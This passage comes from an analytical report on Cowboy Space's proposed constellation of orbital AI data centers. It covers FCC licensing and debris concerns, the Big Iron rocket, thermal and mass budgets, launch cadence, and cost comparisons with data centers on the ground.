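With a five-year life, the company would have to replace the whole constellation every five years and take these risks again each time.

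The totals are upper limits, and the real numbers could be much lower. Cowboy Space said its satellites would steer around other objects throughout their lives, and the rules let it count the risk of a large collision as zero while a satellite can maneuver effectively. But the stranded satellites couldn't maneuver. Each would weigh 20 to 25 metric tons and could stay in orbit for decades or longer because the air at those heights is extremely thin.

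The company also promised not to release debris on purpose, to fit batteries and fuel tanks with safety mechanisms, and to remove stored energy at the end of each satellite's life. The foundation objected that the rules require a numerical assessment, not a promise to "design its satellites to comply." The company can hardly provide one before it has a design, which is a good reason to approve the constellation in phases.

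Reentry is a problem even if everything works as planned. Replacing 20,000 satellites every five years means bringing down 4,000 a year, or 80,000 to 100,000 metric tons of hardware. By comparison, a commonly quoted figure for meteoroids entering the atmosphere is about 50 tons a day, or some 18,000 a year. Some of the hardware would reach the ground or the sea, but much would burn up and leave metal particles in the upper atmosphere. The Secure World Foundation said that scientists don't yet fully understand the effects of reentry on this scale.

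Astronomers worry that the satellites could leave bright streaks across images taken at twilight, because satellites that follow the line between day and night are in sunlight just when the sky below them is getting dark. Some searches for asteroids near the Sun have to be done at twilight. According to New Space Economy, Cowboy Space said it would make its satellites less reflective and work with astronomers, but the company gave no final brightness figures. The satellites' large solar wings and radiators will make them hard to keep dim.

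The foundation admitted that some of these questions may lie outside the FCC's authority and expertise. It suggested a separate inquiry into very large constellations, with help from NASA and other agencies. A phased license would barely slow Cowboy Space's first launches, because the company will have few satellites to launch before the 2030s. But it would give investors less assurance that the company could eventually build the constellation they are paying for.

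The FCC accepted the application for filing on June 12, which means only that it passed an initial review. The agency can still return or reject it, and doesn't appear to have decided by early December. Its approval of SpaceX's much larger plan in November suggests that it won't reject Stampede for its size alone. But SpaceX already operated thousands of satellites, whereas Cowboy Space had none in orbit when it applied.

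### Reason-1

Cowboy Space's first satellite, Reason-1, left Vandenberg Space Force Base in California at 11:32 a.m. on October 1, 2026. It was one of 130 payloads on a SpaceX Falcon 9, according to Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX’s rideshare launch kicks off milestone mission for Starfish Space’s first Otter*. SpaceX runs shared flights called Transporter missions so that operators of small satellites can split the cost of a rocket. NASA's *Transporter-18 SmallSats Encapsulation* (2026) shows some of the payloads packed together before launch.

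According to Yaffe's slides, Cowboy Space finished building the Apex satellite's laser in 2025, and the laser puts out more than 1.3 kilowatts. The company has also built telescopes 10 and 20 centimeters wide to point its beams. By the formula in the section on power beaming, the smaller telescope would make a spot about 13 meters across from 550 kilometers up, and the larger one would make a spot about seven meters across.

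Even without losses in the air, the beam would arrive at an average of about eight watts per square meter with the smaller telescope and about 31 with the larger, or 1% to 3% of noon sunlight. The receiver would have to filter out sunlight or work at night. If the receiver covered the whole spot and turned 40% of the light into electricity, it would produce a little over 400 watts, about half the power in the Defense Department's eight-kilometer test in 2025.

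Yaffe told the FCC that the mission would beam power to Earth and "set power beaming distance records". The eight-kilometer record should be easy to beat, since any satellite is much farther away than that. He also said that, to the company's knowledge, this would be the first demonstration of power beaming from space to the ground. That depends on what counts as a demonstration. *Caltech Team Demonstrates Wireless Power Transfer in Space* (Messier, 2023) reported that a satellite from the California Institute of Technology had already sent detectable power to Earth in 2023. Cowboy Space would have a stronger claim to be first if its receiver produced enough electricity to run something.

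Yaffe's slides set no target for how much power should reach the ground. The most useful results would be how many watts the receiver put out, how long the laser stayed on target and whether the company could repeat the test on later passes. A brief flash on a detector would show that the satellite can aim its laser, which would also help with sending data, but it would show little about whether power beaming could become a business.

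Two months after launch, neither the company nor the press appears to have reported a beaming attempt. This is only weak evidence of a problem, because operators usually spend weeks checking a new satellite before trying anything difficult, and the test also needs a clear sky over the ground station.

### The second satellite and the weather data

The next mission is a test of AI chips in orbit, listed in Yaffe's slides as Mission 2 and scheduled there for the first half of 2027. It appears to be the satellite the company announced in December 2025 as Galactic Brain, since both were to be the company's first with AI chips and were due at about the same time.

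If it is the same mission, the company has lowered its ambitions. In December it described Galactic Brain as its first commercially viable computing satellite, with availability comparable to servers on the ground, according to ISS Tracker. By June it planned to run the GPUs in bursts, measure their performance and collect data on radiation damage. The target launch window had also widened from the first quarter of 2027 to the first half.

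Cowboy Space has already tested GPUs on the ground, including with high-energy particles, but a more modest test in orbit still makes sense because nobody can reproduce every orbital condition on Earth. Forethought had to assume how much computing capacity a satellite loses each year, and data on real failures would help replace that assumption with a measurement. The results could also arrive while Cowboy Space is still designing its large satellites. But a chip that is switched off produces no heat and can't suffer a latch-up, so running the GPUs in bursts won't show how well they would survive continuous work.

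One early use may be weather data. In October Cowboy Space and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began a project to improve how satellites process and transmit weather information, according to EcoPortal's *La NOAA y Cowboy Space Corporation prueban tecnología satelital* (2026). The second satellite would be the natural place to test this, because Reason-1's main payload is a laser.

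Weather data suits orbital computing because it is already in space. A satellite can process its measurements there and send down only the useful part, which saves time and transmission capacity. In March, NVIDIA (2026) named Aetherflux among the companies using its space computing products and listed analysis of images and other data about the Earth as a use for them, alongside orbital data centers. But such work needs far less computing than Stampede would offer. To keep almost 16 million GPUs busy, Cowboy Space would also have to win customers whose data starts on the ground and who could use an ordinary data center instead.

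## The Big Iron announcement of October 2026

On October 26, 2026, Bhatt presented Big Iron, the rocket that would launch Stampede, at an event in Palo Alto called Big Sky Rising, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Cowboy Space's Big Iron Turns a Rocket's Upper Stage* (2026). The design is a two-stage stainless steel rocket 86 meters tall. Its first stage would have nine Clydesdale engines, each burning methane with liquid oxygen and producing 300,000 pounds of thrust. Woodburn reported that the rocket would carry more than 15,000 kilograms to sun-synchronous orbit.

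Matnazarov (2026) reports in *AQŞ kosmosda ulkan hisoblaş tarmoğini yaratmoqçi*, an article on the Uzbek news site Kun.uz, that the rocket is 4.7 meters in diameter and its upper stage has a single engine. The first stage would return for reuse, and the company's animation showed it landing on a platform at sea, as the Falcon 9's does. Big Iron is also the company's name for the data center that the upper stage becomes.

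Press accounts of the event mention no new funding, no named launch customer and no comment from an investor. The company offered to fly other organizations' payloads, but it was presumably still relying on its Series B funding.

The published figures are at least consistent with each other. Big Iron's nine engines would produce 2.7 million pounds of thrust, compared with about 1.7 million for the Falcon 9. That is enough to hold up about 1,220 metric tons. A rocket has to weigh perhaps a fifth less than that to climb briskly, which suggests about 1,000 tons at takeoff. A cylinder of Big Iron's size has a volume of almost 1,500 cubic meters. If tanks fill three quarters of it, they hold about 930 tons of methane and liquid oxygen, which leaves a plausible 70 tons for everything else.

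### Parts that do two jobs

On most launches the upper stage becomes scrap as soon as it releases its payload. Yaffe told Woodburn that anyone who launches a separate satellite full of GPUs must also launch radiators for it, and so is "paying for that same metal twice". Cowboy Space wants to reuse the stage's metal, fluids and gas in orbit.

Engineers have tried versions of this before. Universe Magazine's *Cowboys chipped in for a rocket to launch AI into orbit* compares the design to Explorer 1, the first American satellite, which stayed attached to its last rocket motor in 1958. A closer precedent is Skylab, a space station that NASA converted from an upper stage and launched in 1973. NASA first planned to launch that stage full of fuel and have astronauts fit it out in orbit. It dropped the idea once it had a bigger rocket that could lift the stage empty and already furnished. Cowboy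 Space has an easier job because its computers don't need to go inside the tanks, but its stage still has to work as a rocket first.

The skin is the most important of the shared parts. During launch it carries the rocket's load, and in orbit it is supposed to radiate the heat from the chips. It is made of stainless steel, which emits infrared poorly when bare, so the stage needs a coating that survives launch. Steel also conducts heat badly, so the company can't attach the chips to one end and let the heat spread.

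A fluid therefore has to carry the heat around the skin, and Cowboy Space has chosen ammonia, which the International Space Station also uses in its external cooling loops. Ammonia absorbs so much heat when it boils that boiling about one kilogram a second would take up a megawatt. The vapor would then release the heat as it condensed along the skin.

Woodburn also describes the ammonia as a propellant. The Clydesdale engines burn methane, so the ammonia presumably feeds smaller thrusters that the satellite would use to adjust its orbit, avoid debris and come down at the end of its life. A thruster can heat ammonia with electricity and expel it through a nozzle. The US Air Force tested one in orbit in 1999, and a satellite with a megawatt of solar power would have plenty of electricity to run one.

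Nitrogen is the third shared material. It fills the space left as an engine drains a tank, which keeps the pressure high enough for the pumps to work properly. Many rockets use helium instead because it is very light. Nitrogen weighs seven times as much for the same volume and pressure, but it is cheap, and Cowboy Space plans to use it again to unfold the solar wings.

Sharing parts saves weight, but it also means one failure can disable more than one system. If debris punctured the skin and the ammonia leaked out, the satellite could lose both its cooling and its ability to leave orbit. Valves can limit the loss by closing off a damaged section, though they add weight.

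The two jobs can also conflict. Liquid oxygen is at about −183°C and ammonia freezes at −78°C, so any ammonia pipes along the tank walls would have to stay empty until the tanks had drained and warmed up. Engineers can probably solve this, but nobody has flown a stage that switches from one job to the other.

### Power is easy, heat is harder

Each satellite would measure 132 by 73 meters once unfolded, according to Woodburn. In an August 28 letter, the FCC had asked the company for details including the satellites' dimensions, Nexithon Technologies reported.

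A rectangle that size covers about 9,600 square meters, more than a soccer field. It would receive 13.1 megawatts in full sunlight, and one megawatt is less than 8% of that. The 2,400 square meters of efficient panels calculated earlier would fill a quarter of the rectangle. Cheaper silicon panels, which convert about 20% of the light, would need under 40% of it. Either type would leave room for the extra panels the company would want to run the pumps and make up for aging. The area therefore looks more than sufficient for the power needed, provided that such large wings unfold properly.

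Cooling is a tighter constraint. The stage's skin can radiate only from its outer face. The radiator formula from the first section, with an ε of 0.9 and a temperature of 330 kelvin (57°C), gives about 605 watts per square meter, so shedding one megawatt requires about 1,650 square meters. This ignores heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth. The solar wings could shade the stage from the Sun, but heat from the Earth alone would cancel roughly a tenth of the cooling.

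The upper stage's skin is too small to shed a megawatt at that temperature. The stage is 4.7 meters wide, so it has 14.8 square meters of skin for each meter of length and would have to be about 112 meters long. The whole rocket is only 86 meters long. The company doesn't appear to have published the upper stage's length, but if it is 30 meters, a fairly generous guess, the stage has about 440 square meters of skin and sheds about 270 kilowatts. Nexithon Technologies puts the power of one of SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites at about 250 kilowatts, so the skin could cool roughly one of those.

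Running the skin hotter wouldn't solve the problem. The skin would have to be at about 185°C to shed a megawatt from 440 square meters, and chips generally have to stay below about 100°C. A heat pump could move heat from cool chips to a hot skin, as a refrigerator does, but it would use a good part of the satellite's power.

Cowboy Space therefore almost certainly needs separate radiators. On these assumptions, they would have to provide nearly three quarters of the cooling, with about 600 square meters of panel radiating from both faces. The satellite is large enough to fit them. But Yaffe's point about paying twice for metal would hold for only about a quarter of the cooling, and the company would have to launch radiators for the rest, like everyone else.

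### What changed after May

The October figures differ from those the company gave in May and June.

| | May and June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per satellite | 1 megawatt | About 1 megawatt |
| Weight | 20,000 to 25,000 kg | Rocket carries more than 15,000 kg |
| Computers | About 800 GPUs (792 in Yaffe's slides) | Five Nvidia Vera Rubin racks |
| First flight | By the end of 2028 | December 2028 |

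The two weights may measure different things, so the apparent drop of a quarter or more may not be real. Particle News' *cowboy space raises 275 million to build rockets* gives the May figure as the size of the data center, which includes the rocket's upper stage. A rocket's payload normally excludes that stage, because it is usually thrown away. If the 15,000 kilograms excludes a stage weighing 5,000 to 10,000 kilograms, the total is the same as in May.

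The rocket's size supports that reading. The Falcon 9 has less than two thirds of Big Iron's thrust, yet it can carry around 17,000 kilograms plus its upper stage to a lower orbit and still land its first stage. A rocket as large as Big Iron should be able to put 15,000 kilograms plus its own upper stage into sun-synchronous orbit. However, Matnazarov gives about 15 tons as the mass of the satellite itself.

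The difference matters because weight could be a tighter limit than power. Light solar arrays that have flown on large spacecraft produce about 100 to 150 watts per kilogram, so a megawatt would take 7 to 10 tons of them. Nvidia's earlier 72-GPU racks weigh about 1.4 tons each, so five similar racks would add 7 tons, although the company could remove parts needed only on the ground. The extra radiators would weigh about 3 tons at five kilograms per square meter. Together, these come to 17 to 20 tons, without the steel stage, its engine or any batteries. The design is tight but believable if the 15 tons excludes the stage, but if the stage is included, Cowboy Space needs much lighter equipment than has normally flown.

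The number of GPUs is also hard to compare. Five standard racks hold 360 GPUs, fewer than half of the 792 in Yaffe's slides. But each Rubin GPU contains two large chips, and Nvidia has sometimes counted each chip as a GPU. By that count, five racks hold 720 GPUs, and the design has hardly changed.

The power figures support this explanation. One megawatt divided among 360 GPUs is about 2.8 kilowatts each, including supporting processors and networking, which is reasonable for this hardware. A Vera Rubin rack draws roughly 200 kilowatts, so five use the whole megawatt. June's figure of 1.25 kilowatts per GPU was too low for 792 complete Rubin GPUs at full speed but about right for 792 half-GPUs. If the company was counting halves, the full constellation would have closer to 8 million GPUs than 16 million by the usual count.

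### One combustion chamber so far

The main rocket hardware Cowboy Space has reported testing is a combustion chamber, the part of an engine where fuel and oxygen burn. According to Woodburn, a team of about 30 people built and fired it within 90 days, with the firing at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi in the week before the announcement. That is quick for a new company. New engines commonly fail because the flame burns unsteadily or the walls overheat, and testing early lets the engineers check for both problems.

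Turning a chamber into a complete engine takes much more work. On a test stand, high-pressure tanks can push the propellants into the chamber, but tanks that strong would be too heavy to fly, so a large rocket engine needs turbopumps. These spin very fast, with extremely cold liquid at one end and hot gas driving the other, and they often take longer to develop than the chamber. Cowboy Space then has to fire a complete engine for the length of a flight and run nine together. It also has to build and test the tanks, the flight software and the stage separation system. The landing, the unfolding wings and the radiator are still plans.

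Yaffe told Woodburn that the company was "almost a year ahead of schedule", but the target for the first flight hasn't changed. Universe Magazine's report on the May funding gave it as late 2028, and Aviation Week's *Cowboy Space Details 'Big Iron' Launcher Plans* still put it before the end of 2028. Perhaps only the engine is ahead, or the original schedule had no slack and now has some. With a December target, a one-month delay would push the flight into 2029.

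Other companies' rockets give a rough idea of how long this takes. The table counts from each rocket's public announcement, because outsiders rarely know when design work began.

| Rocket | Announced | First target | First launch | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | September 2005 | 2007 | June 2010 | 4 years 9 months |
| Vulcan (United Launch Alliance) | April 2015 | 2019 | January 2024 | 8 years 9 months |
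| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | September 2016 | By 2020 | January 2025 | 8 years 4 months |
| Neutron (Rocket Lab) | March 2021 | 2024 | Not yet by August 2026 | More than 5 years |
| Zhuque-3 (LandSpace, China) | November 2023 | 2025 | December 2025 | About 2 years |
| Big Iron | May 2026 | December 2028 | | 2 years 7 months planned |

Four of the five missed their first target by years. In August 2026, Neutron's chances of flying that year were shrinking, according to a headline that ran alongside Spaceflight Now's *NASA Administrator ‘extremely confident’ in Artemis 3 mission in 2027* (2026). If Big Iron took as long as the Falcon 9, it would first fly in early 2031, around when the company hopes to match the cost of data centers on the ground. At New Glenn's pace, it would first fly in 2034.

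Zhuque-3 is the encouraging case. Like Big Iron, it is a stainless-steel rocket with nine methane engines and a diameter of 4.5 meters. It reached orbit on its first flight, though its first stage failed to land. But LandSpace had first fired the original version of its engine in 2019 and already reached orbit with it on a smaller rocket. Rocket Lab had to develop a new engine for Neutron. It first fired a complete one in August 2024, and two years later the rocket still hadn't flown. Cowboy Space has about 26 months to get from a combustion chamber to a launch, which would be remarkably fast even with engineers who have done similar work at SpaceX and Blue Origin.

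AST SpaceMobile, which is building satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones, is skipping this step. Foust (2026) reported in *Rolling their own* that AST announced its own rocket, Blacklift, on November 6, also with a first launch planned in about two years. It will use engines from the rocket company Firefly Aerospace and launch from an existing site in Virginia. AST is paying Firefly $1.3 billion: $800 million for a license to build the engines, $250 million for enough engines for three rockets, and $250 million for engineering help.

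That deal is worth about three and a half times everything Cowboy Space had raised by May. Much of the price is for speed and the right to manufacture, so it doesn't show the minimum cost of developing an engine. SpaceX developed the first Falcon 9 for about $300 million, or well over $400 million in today's money, though it already had a working engine and the early version couldn't land. Cowboy Space could conceivably reach a first flight on what it has raised, but it also has to pay for satellites, factories and launch pads. Foust thinks both companies may be underestimating the work.

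A first flight may not produce a working data center either. In May the company planned to put a full one-megawatt data center on its first rocket. New rockets often fail on their first flight, and those that succeed tend to do so only partly. Fortune reported that New Glenn reached orbit on its first attempt but failed to land its booster. Cowboy Space might do better to fly a dummy payload first and risk the expensive GPUs later, but that would delay its first revenue.

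### Eleven launches a day

Each rocket carries one data center, so 20,000 data centers take 20,000 launches. Over ten years, that is 2,000 launches a year, or about five and a half a day.

Even that rate would never fill the constellation, because the company expects each satellite to last only five years. At 2,000 launches a year, the number in orbit would level off at 10,000. Keeping 20,000 in service would take 4,000 launches a year, or about 11 a day.

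SpaceX launched the Falcon 9 about 165 times in 2025, a record for any rocket in a single year. Cowboy Space would need 24 times that rate. Reusing the first stage helps, but every flight would use up an upper stage by design, as every Falcon 9 flight also does. Cowboy Space would therefore have to build 4,000 upper stages a year, each with an engine, a set of solar wings and five racks of GPUs.

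The company wants to fly several times a day from sites it calls Trailheads, each with about four pads, according to Nexithon Technologies. If every pad could launch once every two days, roughly the best that SpaceX has managed, 11 launches a day would take 22 pads, or five or six Trailheads. Landing at sea would also be a bottleneck. If a landing platform needed four days to go out, catch a rocket and bring it home, 11 launches a day would take 44 platforms. Landing back at the launch site avoids the voyage, but the first stage then has to save more fuel for the return, so the rocket can carry less.

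The company could still run a smaller business. With 100 launches a year, more than any rocket except the Falcon 9 has managed, it could keep 500 satellites in orbit with a combined 500 megawatts of power, about as much as one large AI site on the ground. The figure of 20,000 satellites is best understood as the most the company is asking permission for, and it is little guide to how many it could launch in the 2030s.

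### Rides for other customers

Cowboy Space also announced Big Iron Express, a service for customers who want to fly their own payloads. It offers up to a megawatt of power in orbit, for computing or anything else, so customers would pay to use the upper stage's solar wings as well as for the launch. A megawatt is several times what the International Space Station's solar panels produce. Few existing payloads could use that much, though a powerful radar might use much of it.

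Launches are in short supply, and the shortage got worse after the announcement. Foust reported that SpaceX is phasing out the Falcon 9, first for shared flights and later for all commercial missions, and many in the industry expect the company to keep Starship mainly for itself. New Glenn has been out of service since an explosion on its launch pad in May. In mid-November a Vulcan rocket failed on its first mission in nine months. The shortage affects Cowboy Space as well as its potential customers, because the company still needs a launch for its next satellite, Reason-2.

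Outside customers would bring in money and spread the cost of the factory and pads over more flights. They might also pay deposits before the first launch, which would be cheaper for Bhatt and his investors than selling more shares. But they would have reason to worry about delays. According to Universe Magazine, Bhatt decided to build a rocket after talks with several launch companies, because he expected most of them to put their own payloads first. Cowboy Space would have the same incentive, since it wants to launch thousands of its own data centers, so a careful customer would want guaranteed launch dates in the contract.

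Cowboy Space is selling launches on Big Iron, which it hasn't built yet. Yaffe told Woodburn that government customers "want to see a completed rocket". Those customers may also have more rockets to choose from by the time Big Iron flies. New Glenn could return to service early in 2027, and Neutron and Blacklift could be flying by the end of 2028.

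## Whether orbital computing can compete on cost

Bhatt says Big Iron will put Cowboy Space on a path to matching and then undercutting the cost of data centers on the ground. According to Nexithon Technologies, the company has pointed to around 2031 for matching that cost, little more than two years after the rocket's planned first flight. Cowboy Space doesn't appear to have published the launch price, satellite cost or lifespan behind that date, but other researchers have published enough figures to estimate what it would have to achieve.

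### One megawatt for five years

Forethought compared the cost of running data centers on the ground and in orbit for five years, about as long as a Starlink satellite lasts. One megawatt on the ground costs $37.6 million with grid power, including $25.6 million for chips and other computer hardware. The other $12.0 million pays for electricity, cooling, staff and a five-year share of a building that lasts 20 years.

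The chips cost the same in orbit, but a satellite replaces the building and the power supply. Suppose the satellite weighs 25,000 kilograms, the higher of the figures Cowboy Space gave in May, and costs $5 million without its chips. At Forethought's prices for Starlink-type panels, about $1.2 million of that would go on solar power. The rest is a guess at what the radiators, structure, thrusters and laser links would cost in mass production. Forethought also adds 38% to the cost of the satellite and launch to allow for failed chips.

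| Cost over five years, in millions | Ground, grid power | Orbit, launch at $1,500/kg | Orbit, launch at $100/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computer hardware | $25.6 | $25.6 | $25.6 |
| Building, cooling, electricity, staff | $12.0 | | |
| Satellite without chips | | $5.0 | $5.0 |
| Launch | | $37.5 | $2.5 |
| Extra satellites and launches for failed chips | | $16.2 | $2.9 |
| Total | $37.6 | $84.3 | $36.0 |

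At today's launch price, computing in orbit costs more than twice as much as computing on the ground. The costs would be equal if launch fell to about $150 a kilogram, and orbit would be slightly cheaper at $100.

### Why free sunlight saves so little

Chips make up 68% of the cost of computing on the ground, and going to orbit doesn't make them cheaper. Even if the satellite and the launch were free, the operator would save only 32%.

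Electricity is an even smaller share of the total, at about 9%. One megawatt running nonstop for five years uses about 44 million kilowatt-hours, which cost $3.5 million at 8 cents each. The satellite in the table costs more than that before launch, so to save money, an orbital data center also has to replace the building, cooling and staff cheaply.

Idle time also costs more when chips are expensive. If chips on the ground were busy 70% of the time and chips in orbit 60%, each hour of useful work would cost more in orbit, even with free launches.

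Chips in orbit could sit idle if their satellite can't exchange data with the ground fast enough. In *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) calculated that a one-megawatt satellite with a 200-gigabit laser link and four ground stations could exchange at most about 15 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour of computing. A written answer from a chatbot takes perhaps a third of a watt-hour and a few kilobytes, which is far less than 1% of the data the satellite could exchange for that much computing. Work that constantly reads large files stored on Earth could exceed the limit.

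The consulting firm BCG also rules out interactive AI assistants because of the delay in reaching orbit, but this seems too cautious. Light takes about six milliseconds to travel to a satellite at 850 kilometers and back, and people already wait a second or more for many AI answers. Relaying a request through several satellites would take longer, but usually still a fraction of a second.

### What moves the break-even price

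The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the launch price at which one megawatt would cost the same in orbit as on the ground.

| Assumption changed | Break-even launch price |
|---|---|
| None | About $150/kg |
| Satellite weighs 41,000 kg | About $90/kg |
| Satellite costs $8 million without chips | About $30/kg |
| No extra cost for failed chips | About $280/kg |
| Chips busy 60% of the time in orbit, 70% on the ground | None, even with free launches |
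| Ground site runs on its own solar panels and batteries | About $290/kg |

The cost of building the satellite matters as much as the price of launch, though it gets less attention. The model assumes $5 million, or $200 a kilogram. Airlines pay roughly $1,000 a kilogram for a Boeing 737, which Boeing has built in the thousands. Much of a satellite is simpler than an airliner, but nobody has mass-produced megawatt satellites. If the satellite cost about $8.7 million without chips, it would be too expensive even with free launches.

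Weight is also uncertain. Cowboy Space's figures from May work out to 20 to 25 kilograms per kilowatt, while Turyshev estimates 34 to 59. His solar panels, batteries and radiators alone come to about 29, more than Cowboy Space's total. This is partly because he allows for aging panels and for the power used by pumps and other equipment. In Forethought's slower scenario, 1,095 Starship launches put four gigawatts into orbit, which is about 41 kilograms per kilowatt if each carries 150 tons.

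Cowboy Space could still be right about cost if it uses lighter parts. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes combining the solar cells, chips and radiators in the same panels, on 16-megawatt satellites that Starship would launch. Heat would travel a shorter distance, so the satellite would need less plumbing. But almost every component would have to be custom-made.

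### What independent researchers expect

Forethought estimates that orbital data centers would cost the same as those on the ground if launch prices fell to about $100 a kilogram and servers in orbit were 17% lighter than those on the ground. It expects this within three to five years if SpaceX's Starship stays on schedule. An orbital data center would cost $48.2 million per megawatt at a launch price of $250 a kilogram. That would fall to $30.3 million, about a fifth less than on the ground, if launch cost $50 a kilogram and the servers were 54% lighter.

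BCG is much less optimistic. It estimates that one megawatt would cost $660 million to $750 million over 20 years in orbit, compared with $230 million to $300 million on the ground. Cutting launch prices by two thirds, to about $500 a kilogram, and halving the satellite's weight would still leave orbit 1.5 to 1.8 times as expensive as the ground, depending on how many satellites fail. With a mature Starship, larger satellites and few failures, orbit would cost 1.1 to 1.2 times as much.

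Turyshev starts with the cost of building a ground data center without its chips, $10 million to $40 million per megawatt. A satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt can match that only if it costs no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. He leaves out the electricity a ground site uses, which makes the ground look cheaper, and the fact that a building can outlast several satellites, which makes orbit look cheaper.

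Several other estimates give less detail. In *To Boldly Go*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) expect orbital and terrestrial costs to match in the late 2030s, though they think some orbital data centers could be viable sooner. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) compares costs excluding chips and attributes most of the gap to launch costs. McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* is an interview with Philip Johnston, who has a stake in the answer as chief executive of Cowboy Space's rival Starcloud.

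| Estimate | Cost in orbit today | Needed to match the ground | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Higher than on the ground | Launch at about $100/kg | 3 to 5 years, if Starship stays on schedule |
| BCG | 2.5 to 3 times the ground | Not reached in its scenarios | Not this decade |
| Turyshev | Launch alone exceeds the limit | $250 to $1,000/kg for satellite and launch together | No date |
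| Nishball and colleagues | | | Late 2030s |
| Futurum Group | $75 a watt, against $17 on the ground, before chips | | Off-grid sites first |
| Philip Johnston, in McKinsey | Generally higher | Launch at about $500/kg | No date |

Cowboy Space's date of 2031 is at the late end of Forethought's range but years earlier than Nishball and colleagues' estimate. Forethought's range depends on Starship and does not cover when a smaller rocket from a new company could make orbital computing compete on cost.

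Forethought's and BCG's estimates differ mainly because of chips. BCG says GPUs make up about half the cost in orbit, or $330 million to $375 million per megawatt over 20 years, which is more than its estimate for an entire data center on the ground. BCG must therefore expect an orbital operator to buy many more chips or pay much more for them, whereas Forethought assumes chip costs are the same in orbit and on the ground. If BCG is right, cheap launches can't bring the cost of orbital computing down to that of a data center on the ground, and reliability matters more than launch costs.

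Johnston's $500 is hard to reconcile with the other figures. In the model above, computing in orbit would still cost about a third more than on the ground at that price. To break even, he would need a satellite that weighed about 11,000 kilograms per megawatt and cost $3 million without its chips. He told McKinsey that orbital data centers save money because they don't need batteries, backup power or chillers, but Forethought already counts such savings.

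*Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which drew on a study funded by the European Space Agency, concludes that orbital data centers are technically feasible but not yet competitive on cost. It calls for a full comparison of ownership costs and revenue.

### How far launch prices have to fall

Forethought and BCG both use about $1,500 a kilogram for launches today. Turyshev uses the public price of a dedicated Falcon 9, which works out at roughly $3,400 a kilogram. Prices have to fall by a factor of 15 to 34 to reach Forethought's $100 a kilogram.

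Forethought hopes that reusing Starship will make launches cheaper. It assumes each rocket costs $90 million to build. If SpaceX threw the rocket away after each flight, a launch would cost about $475 a kilogram. Flying the first stage ten times would bring that down to $228, and flying both stages ten times would bring it to $93. If both stages flew 25 times, as a well-used Falcon 9 first stage does, the cost would fall to about $51.

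SpaceX caught a returning Starship upper stage for the first time on November 14, 2026, according to Foust, but failed to catch the first stage on the same flight. It had not yet flown an upper stage twice. Forethought's $93 figure depends on flying each stage ten times and spending only about $5 million on operations and repairs per flight.

Regulators could also slow deployment. When Forethought wrote its study, US approvals limited Starship to 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of orbital computing.

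The consulting firm Bain thinks launch costs per unit of computing could fall by as much as 80% by 2035, partly because of trends other than cheaper rockets. An 80% cut would reduce the launch cost in the first table from $37.5 million to $7.5 million. The total would be about $43 million, still 14% more than on the ground.

### Failed chips and old chips

Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, based on a large cluster that Meta ran on the ground. The rate could be lower in orbit, which has no dust or humidity, but Forethought's cost model doesn't include chips lost to radiation damage.

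That omission matters because the satellites Cowboy Space described to the FCC would fly at 830 to 860 kilometers. Forethought expects chips behind a centimeter of aluminum to absorb about 150 rads of radiation a year at 550 kilometers, and 1,000 to 2,000 at 800 kilometers.

When Google exposed one of its AI chips to radiation, memory problems first appeared at about 2,000 rads, but the chip had no permanent failures up to 15,000. A chip in Cowboy Space's orbit could therefore develop memory problems within a year or two, though it might still be working after five. More shielding would help. Forethought estimates that a two-centimeter shell around a satellite with $9 million of chips would cost about $200,000 to launch at $500 a kilogram.

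Losing a whole satellite is worse than losing a few chips. Turyshev calculates that a 10% chance of losing the satellite each year would raise the cost of its computing by 27% over five years. Cowboy Space would lose a megawatt with each failure. Another startup, Orbital Compute, plans 100,000 satellites of about 100 kilowatts each, according to Data Center Frontier's *Comparing Space-Driven Data Center Strategies*. Orbital Compute would lose a tenth as much per failure, but it would have to build and launch far more thrusters, antennas and control systems.

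Chips also go out of date. Forethought estimates that every few years new ones do five to ten times as much work per watt. Chips on the ground age just as quickly, but their owner can put new ones in the same building, while an orbital operator has to launch a new satellite. If testing and waiting for launch took six months, the chips would also lose a tenth of a five-year working life before reaching orbit. That loss would be worth about $2.6 million, slightly more than the launch itself would cost at $100 a kilogram.

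### Paying more to start sooner

Cowboy Space's strongest argument may be the wait for grid power. The company said in May that this wait can average five to seven years or more in major US markets, as quoted in *Cowboy Space raises $275 million to launch AI data centers*. Local opposition is also a growing obstacle. Forethought cites an estimate that such opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025.

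If customers can't get enough computing on the ground, an orbital data center can make money without being cheaper. At the earlier estimate of about $14 million a year, rent would total $70 million over five years. The rent would cover the costs at launch prices of up to about $1,100 a kilogram if the chips were always busy, or up to about $480 if they were busy 70% of the time. This assumes that customers would pay as much for five-year-old chips as for new ones, so the real limits are lower.

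The best reply to this argument is that developers can also build quickly on the ground. The AI company xAI opened its Memphis data center in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Forethought puts the five-year cost of a site with solar panels and gas backup at $36.8 million per megawatt, slightly less than the cost of a site on the grid. A developer who can't get turbines could use solar panels and enough batteries to last several days, which would raise the cost to $42.5 million. A developer who can build either kind of site has no reason to pay more than about $5 million extra per megawatt for speed.

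Futurum Group agrees that orbit would match off-grid sites first and that sites on the grid would remain cheaper for most work. It argues that ground costs are rising, which would help Cowboy Space. Cheaper batteries could lower them. At $175 per kilowatt-hour of storage, batteries make up 69% of the construction cost of Forethought's battery-powered supply. If that price fell to $50, the site would cost about $10 million less per megawatt to build.

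Forethought thinks chip production, rather than power, could become the limit by the time Starship is ready. Companies short of chips would presumably put them where they cost least to run, and sending them to orbit wouldn't increase the supply.

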